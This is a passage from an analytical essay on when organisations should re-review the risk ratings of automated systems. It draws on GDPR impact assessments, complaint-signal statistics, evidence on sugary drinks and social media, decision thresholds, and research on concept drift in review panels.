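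Lawyers will notice new statutes and court decisions. PANELFIT counts a court decision as a possible change of risk even if the statute stays the same. Changes in public expectations have no official date, so the shop can use dated events as substitutes, such as a regulator's consultation, a new advertising code or a competitor's decision to stop promoting the same products. Waiting for a law would usually be too late, because a law on sugary drinks tends to follow years of public argument.

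No list of events will cover everything, so people outside the team should also be able to request a review. WP29, the group in which the EU's data protection authorities worked together until 2018, suggests in its guidelines on data protection that an organisation's data protection officer or chief information security officer could propose an assessment.

### The duty in EU law

EU law already makes a change in risk a compulsory trigger for some reviews. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35(11) requires a review where necessary, and "at least when there is a change of the risk" from the processing. An organisation that knows the risk has changed therefore cannot wait for the next scheduled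 review.

Read literally, though, Article 35(11) only requires the organisation to check whether it is processing the data in accordance with the assessment. The food shop could pass this check by running its recommender as the assessment described, even if the assessment had become wrong. The check also requires an existing assessment, and a system that seemed low-risk at launch may never have had one.

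In its 2017 guidelines, known as WP248, the Article 29 Working Party (WP29) applied the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to existing high-risk processing whose risks have changed. The risks can change even if the software doesn't. WP29 wrote that a DPIA may become necessary because "the organisational or societal context for the processing activity has changed", and gave two examples: "the effects of certain automated decisions have become more significant", and new groups of people have become vulnerable to discrimination. Because WP29 wrote only that a DPIA "may" become necessary, a changed context is a reason to reassess the risk but doesn't automatically require a full DPIA.

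The same guidelines show how a low-risk system can become high-risk. WP29 lists nine criteria for high risk and considers that processing that meets two will usually need a DPIA. It gives the example of a website that advertises vintage car parts based on what visitors have viewed or bought there. That site meets one criterion, evaluation or scoring, and probably needs no DPIA. An EU version of the food shop would be similar at launch. If it then grew to two million customers and let children order school lunches, it would meet two more criteria, large-scale processing and vulnerable people.

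Public concern about diabetes would not obviously mean that the shop met another criterion. The criterion on automated decisions would apply only if the shop concluded that its recommendations now affect customers significantly, because WP29 excludes processing with little or no effect. A shop that only counted criteria could therefore miss the diabetes problem, even though it fits the passage on changed social context well.

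The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced WP29, has since included this kind of change in a template. Section 0.5 of the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists reasons for carrying out a DPIA, including a change in the risks of an existing high-risk activity. The organisation can tick separate boxes for changed processing and a changed organisational or societal context, and then has to explain how. The template creates no new legal duty, but an organisation that uses it has to consider social context separately from its own changes to the system. The EDPB invited comments until 9 June 2026 and planned to finalise the template after that. National authorities would then adopt it or make their own templates compatible with it.

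The template has no field for how the organisation would notice such a change. According to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), an organisation should document its methods for monitoring and reviewing the assessment elsewhere. They can go in the launch record. The EDPB also wants separate descriptions of the risks that exist when everything works as designed and the risks caused by malfunctions and attacks. Promoting sugary drinks to people who like them belongs in the first group, so the food shop's assumptions would go in that part of the form.

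In its checklist, the UK's ICO gives organisations a simpler rule of thumb, which is to carry out a new DPIA if the nature, scope, context or purposes of the processing change.

### Recording complaints and overrides

In Canada, the only changes that require an updated assessment are those a department makes to its own system, so new evidence of harm would not bring an assessment forward. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides (cases where a person rejects the system's decision or assessment). Departments would then have to use these findings to identify problems and take corrective action. The earlier text only required them to monitor outcomes on a schedule.

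In its summary of the June 2025 amendments to the directive, the Government of Canada mentions enhanced testing and monitoring but not complaints or overrides, so it's unclear from the summary whether the proposed duty became binding. The proposed duty also wasn't a trigger in the sense used here, because a department could correct the individual mistakes behind a series of complaints without revisiting the impact level.

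Overrides are useful because they come from people who have seen the case. If caseworkers used to reject 2% of a system's recommendations and now reject 6%, something has changed in the system, the cases or the caseworkers' view of what is acceptable. But a low override rate is only weak evidence that the system is working acceptably, because staff who trust a system too much also reject few of its recommendations. Systems that nobody can override don't provide this evidence. The food shop, which removed human review, would have to rely on complaints and sales data instead.

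### Finding a signal in complaints

A rise in complaints may only mean that a system has more users. Drug safety researchers have a similar problem, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. One of their methods is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular side effect with the same share for all other drugs. An organisation can do this with its automated systems:

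ratio = (share of complaints about this system that mention the harm) / (share of complaints about the other systems that mention it)

Suppose a company has received 600 complaints about one system, 30 of which mention a particular harm, and 5,000 about its other systems, 50 of which mention it. The shares are 5% and 1%, so their ratio is 5. If the system's users doubled and every kind of complaint about it doubled too, the ratio would stay the same.

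Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts differ from what equal shares would give. In this example it is about 60, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 3.2 to 7.8. With three complaints out of 60 instead of 30 out of 600, the ratio would still be 5, but the interval would run from 1.6 to 15.6.

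Publicity can raise the ratio without any change in the system. If a news report prompts 40 more people to complain about the harm, the count becomes 70 out of 640 and the ratio rises to almost 11. The company can check when the events in the new complaints took place. If most of them happened months before the news report, people are probably reporting more, and the harm may be no more frequent than before. The complaints may still be true and may show that the earlier count was too low.

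The ratio can also hide a harm. If a week of failed deliveries adds 1,200 complaints about the same system, the original 30 become 30 out of 1,800, and the ratio falls to 1.7, below the usual threshold. The ratio also falls when the other systems share the fault. If the company's other recommenders also promote sugary drinks and 250 of their 5,000 complaints mention it, the ratio is 1, and none of the systems seems unusual.

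Drug researchers often don't know how many people take each drug, but most companies know how many people use each system, so they can also calculate complaints per user. Suppose the first system has two million users and the others have five million in total. The harm appears in 15 complaints per million users for the first system and 10 per million for the others, a ratio of only 1.5. The proportional ratio was much higher because the first system receives few complaints of other kinds. The company needs both ratios, and neither is an estimate of how many people the system has harmed.

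Complaints will be a poor guide to when the food recommender needs review, whatever the calculation. Few customers complain about being offered a drink they like, and someone who develops diabetes years later is unlikely to blame a recommendation. Complaints work better where people can see the decision and its effect, such as when a system refuses a loan or stops a benefit.

### False alarms

Every indicator sometimes goes off by chance. If an organisation checks 200 systems each month and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can expect

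200 × 12 × 0.01 = 24 false alarms a year

With one indicator per system and reviews at $20,000 each, as in the earlier examples, 24 needless reviews would cost $480,000. If each system had five independent indicators with the same false-alarm rate, it would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm each month, which would lead to about 118 needless reviews a year across the organisation.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often ratings go wrong. If one rating in eight goes wrong each year, a rough guess based on the medical studies, 25 of the 200 systems would have a wrong rating. If the triggers caught 15 of these and the single indicator gave 24 false alarms, fewer than two alarms in five would be real. With five indicators and 118 false alarms, only about one alarm in six would be real, even if the triggers caught all 25.

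Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses smaller harms. An alternative is to wait for a second month above the threshold. If the months were independent, this would reduce the 24 false alarms to roughly one every four years. In practice the same customers or the same broken complaint form may cause both readings, so the reduction will be smaller. Waiting an extra month also allows about $33,000 more harm from a system that does $400,000 of harm a year under a wrong rating. A second reading makes sense for noisy monthly figures such as sales, but not for a health agency's finding or a child's injury.

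### A short triage before the full review

A cheaper way to deal with false alarms is to have someone examine each one briefly before the organisation commits to a full review. This person should come from outside the team that runs the system, and should have a fixed time to decide, such as five working days. Four questions are usually enough:

1. Are the data right? One customer may have sent twenty complaints, or a new form may have changed how staff classify them.
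2. Which assumption in the launch record does the alarm contradict? If it contradicts none, it may point to a kind of harm that nobody considered at launch, which is a reason to review and no reason to dismiss it.
3. If the alarm is real, could the severity rating change?
4. Could people come to serious harm before a full review is finished? If so, the organisation should restrict the system while it investigates.

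The person then either orders a full review or closes the alarm with a written reason. Several alarms can each look too weak to act on, so the organisation can also require a full review when a third alarm about the same system is closed within a year.

If triage costs $500 per alarm, examining all 39 alarms would cost $19,500. Correctly closing 20 of the 24 false ones would save $400,000 in review costs. But wrongly closing a real alarm about the system that causes $400,000 of harm a year, half a year before its next scheduled review, would allow another $200,000 of harm. Two such mistakes would cancel out the saving.

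The person doing the triage therefore doesn't need to believe that the rating is probably wrong. A review is worth bringing forward when

p > C / (H × w)

where p is the chance that the rating is wrong, C the cost of the review, H the yearly harm under a wrong rating, and w the years until the next scheduled review. For the $400,000 system with half a year to wait, the threshold is 20,000 / (400,000 × 0.5), or 10%. With only two months to wait it rises to 30%, because the scheduled review will soon find the problem anyway.

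H has to come from a plausible bad case here too. If the food shop used its launch estimate of $4,000 a year, the threshold would be 1,000%, and the shop would close every alarm, including one raised by the health agency's finding on sugary drinks.

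## Weighing new evidence of harm

A health agency's finding on sugary drinks gives the food shop a good reason to start a review, but the finding concerns the drinks and not the recommender. The drinks could be very harmful while the recommender made no difference, because customers would have bought the same ones without it. The recommender could also greatly increase sales of a product that turned out to be harmless. The reviewers therefore need to answer three separate questions:

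| Question | Evidence that can answer it | In the food shop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product or content cause harm? | Randomised trials, and cohort studies that follow people for years | Do sugary drinks cause diabetes? |
| Does this system increase people's exposure to it? | Experiments that hide or change the system's output for a random group, and natural experiments | Do customers buy more sugary drinks because of the recommendations? |
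| How much harm does the system add? | A calculation that combines the other two answers | How many extra cases of diabetes result? |

### Whether sugary drinks cause diabetes

In *Burdens of type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease attributable to sugar-sweetened beverages*, Lara-Castor, O’Hearn and colleagues (2025) estimate that sugary drinks accounted for 2.2 million new cases of type 2 diabetes worldwide in 2020, or 9.8% of the total. They combined surveys of what 2.9 million people drink, earlier research on how much the drinks raise a person's risk, and estimates of new cases in 184 countries, then compared the result with a world without sugary drinks. The share was 24.4% in Latin America and the Caribbean but 3.1% in Southeast and East Asia, so a shop in Singapore that used the world figure could overstate the local harm about threefold.

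The researchers say their estimates do not prove cause and effect. Most of the risk figures come from cohort studies, which record what people drink and then follow their health for years. People who drink a lot of soda may also exercise less or eat worse, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but it would have to assign thousands of people to drink soda for years.

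Other estimates of the diabetes risk from sugar-sweetened drinks vary. *The oral und systemic health risks of sugar consumption*, a review of earlier reviews, puts the increase at 13% to 31% for each daily serving. Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin (2025) used a deliberately conservative method in *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat, sugar-sweetened beverages* and found an average increase of at least 8% across the range of normal consumption. They gave the evidence only two stars, which means the relationship is weak or the studies are inconsistent, but still supported advice to limit the drinks.

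Assumptions can matter even more than data. Lara-Castor and colleagues attribute about 258,000 deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2020 to sugary drinks, while the Global Burden of Disease project attributes fewer than 14,000. One reason is that the project left out the harm that the drinks cause through weight gain. A reviewer who reads only one of these studies could be wrong by a factor of almost 19. The two estimates are much closer for diabetes deaths, at about 80,000 and 53,000. The shop can reasonably treat the link with diabetes as probable and its size as uncertain.

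### Whether the recommender increases sales

A purchase that follows a recommendation isn't necessarily a result of it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) tested this on Amazon by studying products that had a sudden surge of visitors. If the visitors also clicked through to a recommended product that had no surge of its own, the recommendation had probably sent them there. Only about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were causal, and the paper treats that as an upper bound because people would have found some of the products another way.

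Ranking can still change how much people buy. *Personalization in E-Grocery* (Scherpinski and Lessmann, 2021) reports a randomised field experiment in which an online grocer earned 7% more revenue when it gave customers a long personalised ranking instead of a short one. The experiment measured revenue, not sugar, so it makes an effect on sugary drinks plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

Researchers have also tried to get online shoppers to buy healthier products. A trial in Singapore ranked the healthiest products first, added colour-coded labels, suggested healthier swaps and showed shoppers how healthy their carts were. The average cart improved from grade C to grade B, according to *Nudges improve food choices and cut calories when shopping for groceries online* (2025), a media release from Duke-NUS, the medical school that ran the trial. Because the school tested the four features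 together, the trial can't show how much the ranking contributed.

Results from real shops are weaker. In *Nudging customers towards healthier food and beverage purchases*, Stuber, Lakerveld and colleagues (2022) report a randomised trial in a Dutch online supermarket. They analysed purchases by 11,775 shoppers and found no overall effect from labels, healthier swaps or both. The labels raised the healthy share of purchases by 2.4 percentage points in deprived areas and lowered it by 1.6 points elsewhere. The swaps covered foods such as bread and pasta but not soft drinks. Stuber and colleagues cite an estimate that product labels have up to 17 times less effect on real customers than on people in simulated shops. That estimate is a reason for caution about the trial in *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions*. Positioning and swaps each reduced the saturated fat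 in shopping baskets in that trial, but participants didn't spend their own money or receive the food.

None of these experiments measured whether a shop's own recommender sells more sugary drinks. The food shop can find out by enlarging the monthly test in its launch record to hide the recommendations from 10,000 of its 20,000 customers instead of 400. The threshold then falls from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. The shop should also keep the same customers in each group for several months. If it draws new groups every month, some customers will bring habits they formed while seeing the recommendations into the group that doesn't see them, and the test will underestimate the effect.

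### From extra sales to extra cases

The reviewers can now combine the two answers:

extra cases a year = customers × yearly risk of diabetes × increase in risk per daily drink × extra drinks per customer per day

In the earlier example, the recommender sold 16,000 sugary drinks a month to 20,000 customers. If it caused a quarter of those sales, as with the clicks on Amazon, it added 4,000 drinks a month, or about 0.0066 per customer per day. Suppose that 0.4% of adults develop diabetes each year, close to the world rate implied by Lara-Castor and colleagues, and that a daily drink raises the risk by 20%. Then the recommender adds about one case every ten years. If the shop grows to two million customers with the same habits, it adds about 11 cases a year. Using the range of 13% to 31% for the increase in risk gives 7 to 16 cases a year.

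The calculation assumes that customers drink what they buy and keep doing so for years. If half the extra drinks only replace drinks from another shop, the 11 cases become five or six. If all the extra drinks go to customers with three times the average risk, the 11 cases become about 32. So knowing who buys the drinks can matter more than knowing the exact risk per drink.

The harm per drink can also change after launch. On 30 December 2022, Singapore introduced Nutri-Grade labels, which grade packaged drinks from A to D by sugar and saturated fat. C and D drinks must carry the label, and companies may not advertise D drinks. Duke-NUS's *Nutri-Grade labels help cut sugary drink consumption and drive industry reformulation* (2026) describes a study of household purchases from 2019 to 2024. The sugar that households bought in packaged drinks fell by 18%, or 3.1 grams a day, and purchases of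 C and D drinks fell by 44%. Manufacturers also changed their recipes, which lowered sugar content by 21%. A food shop that still used its old estimate of harm per drink could therefore overestimate the recommender's harm.

It is harder to say how much of this the labels on the shelf achieved. *Effectiveness of Nutri-Grade Measures and Advertising Restrictions* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Health, reports that the median sugar level of packaged drinks fell from 7.1% in 2017 to 4.6% in 2023. But it had already reached 4.6% in the 2021 financial year, according to the ministry's *Rollout of Nutri-Grade Mark on 30 December 2022*. Manufacturers had known about the labels since October 2019 and may have changed their recipes early, though other causes could also have contributed. The ministry also cites a fall in residents' daily sugar intake from 60 to 56 grams between 2018 and 2022,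 but almost all of that period came before the labels became compulsory.

A randomised trial separates the effect of the labels from these other changes. In *A randomized trial to evaluate the impact of Singapore’s forthcoming Nutri-grade front-of-pack*, Shin, Puri and Finkelstein (2023) had 138 people shop with and without the labels, in random order and with a real chance of having to pay for what they chose. With the labels, their drinks contained 1.51 grams less sugar per serving, but the overall quality of their groceries did not measurably improve. Less sugar from drinks doesn't necessarily mean a healthier diet, so a shop that removes sugary drinks from its recommendations should check what customers buy instead.

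### Social media and adolescent mental health

With social media recommendations, researchers disagree even about whether the product causes harm. The US Surgeon General's advisory *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) warned that the evidence did not show social media to be safe enough for children and adolescents. It cited research in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. That December, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

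The two reports are compatible because they asked different questions, and the answer to both can be no. The Surgeon General asked whether anyone had shown social media to be safe, and the committee asked whether anyone had shown it to be harmful across a population. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* makes a similar distinction and criticizes the two sides in the debate for not addressing each other's arguments.

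The best-known dispute is between the American psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers. Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argues that smartphones and social media are a main cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Odgers reviewed the book in *Nature* and argued that the science does not support this. Her best argument is that causation may run the other way, since studies that find a link over time suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. She also pointed to other possible causes, such as economic hardship and exposure to violence.

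A study from Manchester has since strengthened her case. Its researchers followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. PsyPost's *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause* reports that more time on social media did not predict a later rise in symptoms, in boys or girls, whether pupils posted and chatted or only scrolled. However, yearly surveys can miss effects that appear within days, and an average can hide harm to a minority. Haidt and Rausch (2026) cite other longitudinal studies in which earlier use did predict later depression.

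Experiments can show which way causation runs. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid thousands of US adults to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Critics of Haidt see such small effects as evidence against his argument.

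A small average improvement can still affect many people. Suppose 10% of a platform's users have symptoms above a clinical cut-off, scores follow a normal distribution, and everyone's score improves by 0.06 standard deviations. The share above the cut-off falls to about 9%, which means about 100,000 fewer people above it on a platform with ten million users. This is an illustration, not an estimate of a recommender's effect on adolescents, because the experiment involved adults and a whole platform.

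Haidt and Rausch also argue that some null results hide a benefit for depression because the researchers combined different results. They cite a trial by Meta in which people who used social media less had better mental health. Participants in all these trials know they have given up social media, so some may report feeling better because they expect to. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* has the further problem that its participants, aged 18 to 24, could choose whether to take a week's break, and those who expected to benefit were probably more willing to try it.

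Trials may also understate the effect, because a teenager who leaves Instagram still lives among friends who use it. This objection is fair, but it makes Haidt's theory hard to test on individuals. A better test would restrict social media use across whole schools or countries at once. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, may provide one, although it tests the effect of social media as a whole and not of any company's recommendations.

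In the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Rausch classify bullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) as direct harms, separate from depression and anxiety. They describe the evidence for these direct harms as overwhelming. This is their strongest argument, because a victim of blackmail can identify the cause of the distress without a statistical study. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, adds that millions of young people report such harms each year. But to re-rate a recommender, a company also has to know how many of these cases began with a recommendation, such as a suggested contact, rather than with a private message that the recommender had no part in.

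In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in a Los Angeles trial about whether several platforms had harmed a young user through addictive design. *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel, reports that the companies blamed the plaintiff and her parents and said that the scientific evidence was merely correlational. The jury found against the companies. The verdict can't settle what social media does to adolescents in general, because it concerns one person and a civil jury only has to find the claim more likely true than not. But the trial produced evidence that academic researchers rarely have about what the companies knew.

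The same month, the EU announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the regulator can find a breach without proving that TikTok made any particular teenager ill. TikTok can contest the findings before a final decision.

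There is much less evidence about the recommenders themselves. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so ranking does increase exposure. The researchers were studying politics, not adolescent mental health. A platform could run the same experiment on sleep, mood and exposure to content about self-harm, and its reviewers would learn more from the results than from another survey of screen time.

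### How much evidence a remedy needs

An organisation doesn't have to wait until researchers agree. Suppose a measure costs m whether or not the concern is true, and prevents harm h if it is true. If p is the probability that the concern is true, the expected benefit is p × h, so the measure is worthwhile when

p > m / h

A measure that costs $50,000 and would prevent $1,000,000 of harm is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 5%. The triage rule for bringing a review forward uses the same reasoning, with the cost of the review as m.

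h is the harm the measure would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. If the measure would prevent only a fifth of the $1,000,000, the threshold rises to 25%. The cost m has to include any harm the measure causes. Restricting social media, for example, may cut off a lonely teenager from the only people who offer support.

When several measures are available, the organisation should compare each with the next milder one. The figures here are invented:

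| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the concern is true | Threshold by itself | Threshold compared with the milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit sugary drinks to one per page | $10,000 | $400,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Stop recommending sugary drinks | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | 5% | 6.7% |
| Switch off the recommender | $600,000 | $1,100,000 | 55% | Never worthwhile |

At a probability of 6%, removing the drinks would be worth its cost, but the limit is still the better choice. Removal would cost $40,000 more than the limit and prevent another $600,000 of harm if the concern is true, so the extra spending is worthwhile only above a probability of 6.7%. Switching off the recommender would cost $550,000 more than removing the drinks and prevent only $100,000 more harm, so it would be a mistake even if the concern were certainly true.

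The National Academies' committee reasoned similarly. It did not find the causal evidence convincing but still recommended common standards for platform design, which need much less proof than a ban would.

The 5% in the example has nothing to do with the 5% that researchers often use for statistical significance. A study can fail to reach significance while the probability of harm stays well above the threshold for action. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that the recommender increases sales of sugary drinks. They run a test that would detect the effect half of the time if it existed and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to

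(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

They should still stop recommending the drinks. If the test could detect the effect 95% of the time, the same null result would reduce the probability to 1.3%, and even the cheapest measure in the table would no longer be worthwhile.

### Provisional measures and experiments

When the answer is uncertain, the organisation can adopt a measure for a limited time. If removing sugary drinks from the recommendations costs $50,000 a year, doing so for three months costs about $12,500. It also prevents less harm, so the m/h threshold stays the same. But the organisation can learn more before deciding on the rest of the year.

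The food shop will learn most if it applies the measure to a random half of its customers. Over three months, it would pay about $6,250 and find out how much sugar the recommender adds to people's shopping. It would still need the medical studies to know whether the extra sugar causes diabetes, because the disease takes years to develop. If the harm could be serious and irreversible, the shop should protect the customers at most risk from the start and randomise only the others.

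Before an experiment with a temporary restriction starts, the organisation should write down what it will measure, which result would end the restriction and which would make it permanent. Someone outside the team should hold the data, because a company has a motive to stop an experiment that is going badly for its product. The restriction also needs an end date and a default outcome if nobody has made a decision by then. Without a default, it may stay in place because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it. If the concern involves serious harm, the default should be to keep the restriction until someone has reviewed the results.

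Some measures are harder to reverse than they look. The shop can put sugary drinks back in its recommendations in an afternoon, but a platform that closes teenagers' accounts may not be able to restore their friendships.

### The objection that the rule rewards alarm

Anyone who wants a company to act can lower the probability threshold for action by claiming a larger harm. If campaigners say that a recommender does $1 billion of harm, a $50,000 measure is justified when the probability of that harm is only 0.005%, and almost any worry would meet that threshold. This concern is realistic, as Mansfield (2025) describes how new technologies repeatedly set off fears about children and argues that governments have based health policy on inconsistent or non-causal evidence of online harms.

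The first reply is that p must be the probability of a harm of size h. The 0.005% threshold therefore applies to the probability of a $1 billion harm, which may be far lower than the probability of some harm. The reviewers should estimate the chance of small, medium and large harms separately and add up the expected harm that the measure would prevent. If they estimate a 10% chance of $100,000 in harm, a 1% chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion, the expected harm is $10,000 + $10,000 + $1,000 = $21,000, so the $50,000 measure is not worthwhile.

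Reviewers may still overestimate p, the probability that an alarm is real, and are most likely to do so when they mainly hear about the most frightening concerns. If an organisation spends $50,000 on each of 20 alarms, and acting on a real one prevents $1,000,000 of harm, it breaks even when one in 20 is real. If only one in 100 is real, it spends $1,000,000 to prevent an average of $200,000 of harm, a loss of $800,000. The organisation can guard against overestimating p by recording the probability it gives each alarm and later checking how many proved real.

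Companies can exploit the rule as well, by exaggerating m or treating every gap in the research as a reason for a low p. They have a stronger motive to do so, because they pay for the measure while their customers suffer the harm. The people who estimate m, h and p should therefore have no budget or campaign that depends on the answer.

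## Judging a change in social norms

Suppose the food shop had known at launch exactly how many extra cases of diabetes its recommender would cause, but had rated the severity as low because it thought what adults drink is their own business. That rating could still become outdated if people came to expect shops to share the responsibility. EU guidance treats a changed social context as a reason to reassess the risk, but a review panel still has to decide whether norms have changed and what the change means for the rating.

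### How values change around a technology

Ibo van de Poel, in *Design for value change* (2018), distinguishes five ways in which values can change after a technology has been designed. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did in the last century. An existing value can become relevant to a technology for the first time. Values can change in priority, people can come to understand a value differently, and they can translate the same value into different practical requirements.

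These changes affect different parts of a rating. If health becomes relevant to recommenders, the shop has to add a harm to its list. If health gains priority over convenience, a harm already on the list becomes more severe. If people come to think that a choice steered by software isn't fully free, the shop loses its original reason for the low rating. If people only want health protected in a new way, such as by sugar labels beside each recommendation, the shop may need different controls while the rating stays the same.

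Technology can itself change social norms, which the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls techno-moral change. With two colleagues, he explored how a pill against obesity could alter ideas about who is responsible for a person's weight. Before the food shop had a recommender, it showed every customer the same shelves, and nobody expected it to protect customers with diabetes individually. Now that it can choose what each customer sees, people may ask why it doesn't. The shop could not have found this norm in a survey before launch, because the norm depends on what the recommender made possible.

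### When a harm becomes rarer

A panel's judgement can also change for reasons that have little to do with values. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers used other people's earlier scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

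For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the other half, it began to fall after the first 96 proposals and reached about 4% for the last 72. By the end, these students were more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than at the start. The first group's standards did not change.

The researchers found the same effect when students looked for threatening faces or for blue dots among purple ones. In the dot task, the effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered $10 bonuses for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, students grew less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue.

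A company that fixes its worst systems could create the same conditions for its review panel. If the panel used to see discriminatory hiring tools every month and now sees mostly product recommenders, it may start to judge the recommenders as seriously harmful. After a run of dangerous systems, the panel may be too lenient with a moderately harmful one.

The effect on a real panel may be smaller, because the students made hundreds of decisions alone, while a panel discusses a few cases at length and has written criteria. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used the same design with 138 students in Germany, who decided whether short descriptions of behaviour indicated mental illness. Their concept of mental illness widened, but the effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that a study of that size would miss it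 about one time in three. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is universal, since other researchers have found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

Feedback can reverse the tendency to widen a category as examples of it become rarer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), participants judged dots in two rounds, and in each round the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Review panels seldom get such feedback, because nobody can tell them the correct severity of a harm, so they are more likely to widen the category of harm than to narrow it.

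### The widening of harm concepts

Whole societies also widen their concepts of harm. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam found that six concepts had expanded in psychology: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Each had expanded horizontally, to cover new kinds of behaviour or experience, and vertically, to cover milder ones.

The meaning of "bullying" has widened in two ways, according to *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (2023). In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful child. People now also apply it to behaviour in offices and on social media (horizontal creep) and to single incidents (vertical creep). Haslam's case studies establish that the definitions widened, but they can't show whether they widened because harm became rarer, as Levari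 and colleagues' experiments might suggest.

A review panel can check for the two kinds of creep separately. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) proposes keeping an inventory of the bad consequences that data processing can have, and updating it as technology, the economy and society develop. A panel that kept such an inventory could compare today's version with the one from the system's launch. A new entry would suggest horizontal creep, and a higher rating for an old entry would suggest vertical creep.

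Neither kind is necessarily a mistake. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (2025) describes how people after the Second World War used "racism" mainly for the belief that some races are naturally superior. Software has no beliefs, so a lending model that turned away applicants from one ethnic group could hardly have counted as racist. Some later definitions include any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, whether or not anyone intends it. The applicants lose the same loans under either definition, but the wider one lets a panel see the harm to them, so the change is a good candidate for moral learning.

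Widening a definition can also do harm. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes the hypothesis that a broader idea of mental disorder helps doctors detect illness and reduces stigma, but also encourages overdiagnosis and unnecessary medication. A platform that rated every sad post as a sign of illness might identify more users in danger, but also send crisis messages to thousands who had only had a bad day. So when a panel gives a higher rating than its predecessor did, it may have learnt something or only changed its standard.

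### Re-rating a fixed set of old cases

To find out whether its yardstick has moved, a panel can re-rate old cases alongside the system under review. It might take 20 systems that an earlier panel rated, with the files as they stood at the time, and mix in the new case. The members rate all 21 in random order without seeing the earlier ratings. The facts in the 20 old files are the same as before, so a consistent change in their ratings must come from the people doing the rating. The panel can then calculate

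change specific to the system = (new rating − old rating) − average change in the old cases

Suppose the panel raises its rating of the food recommender from level 1 to level 3 on a four-level scale, and its average rating of the old cases rises from 2.1 to 2.6. The old cases rose by 0.5, so 1.5 levels of the recommender's 2-level increase are specific to the recommender. If the recommender had risen by only one level and the old cases by 0.9, almost all of the recommender's increase would reflect a change in the panel.

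A small set of old cases gives an unreliable answer. If the changes in individual cases have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average change across 20 cases has a standard error of 0.6/√20, or about 0.13, so an average rise of 0.5 is unlikely to be chance. With five cases, the standard error is about 0.27, and chance could explain the same rise.

Higher ratings for old cases may reflect moral learning rather than error, so the panel has to look at which ratings rose. If the increase is confined to systems that promote products to children, and the members can name a harm that the earlier panel ignored, they have probably recognised a new norm. The company should then re-review any of those systems that it still runs. If the ratings of all cases, including trivial ones, rose by about the same amount and nobody can say why, the panel is probably using the scale differently. It should then correct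 for the shift before it changes any controls.

The company can also test whether the mix of cases affects the rating. Half the panel rates the recommender alongside mostly serious cases, and the other half rates it alongside mostly mild ones. Society's norms are the same for both halves, so a clear difference between their ratings would come from the mix.

The psychological research suggests some rules for choosing and using the old cases:

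- Include some very severe ones. Albrecht and Spektor describe a later study by Levari in which more extreme examples of the rarer category reduced or eliminated the widening.
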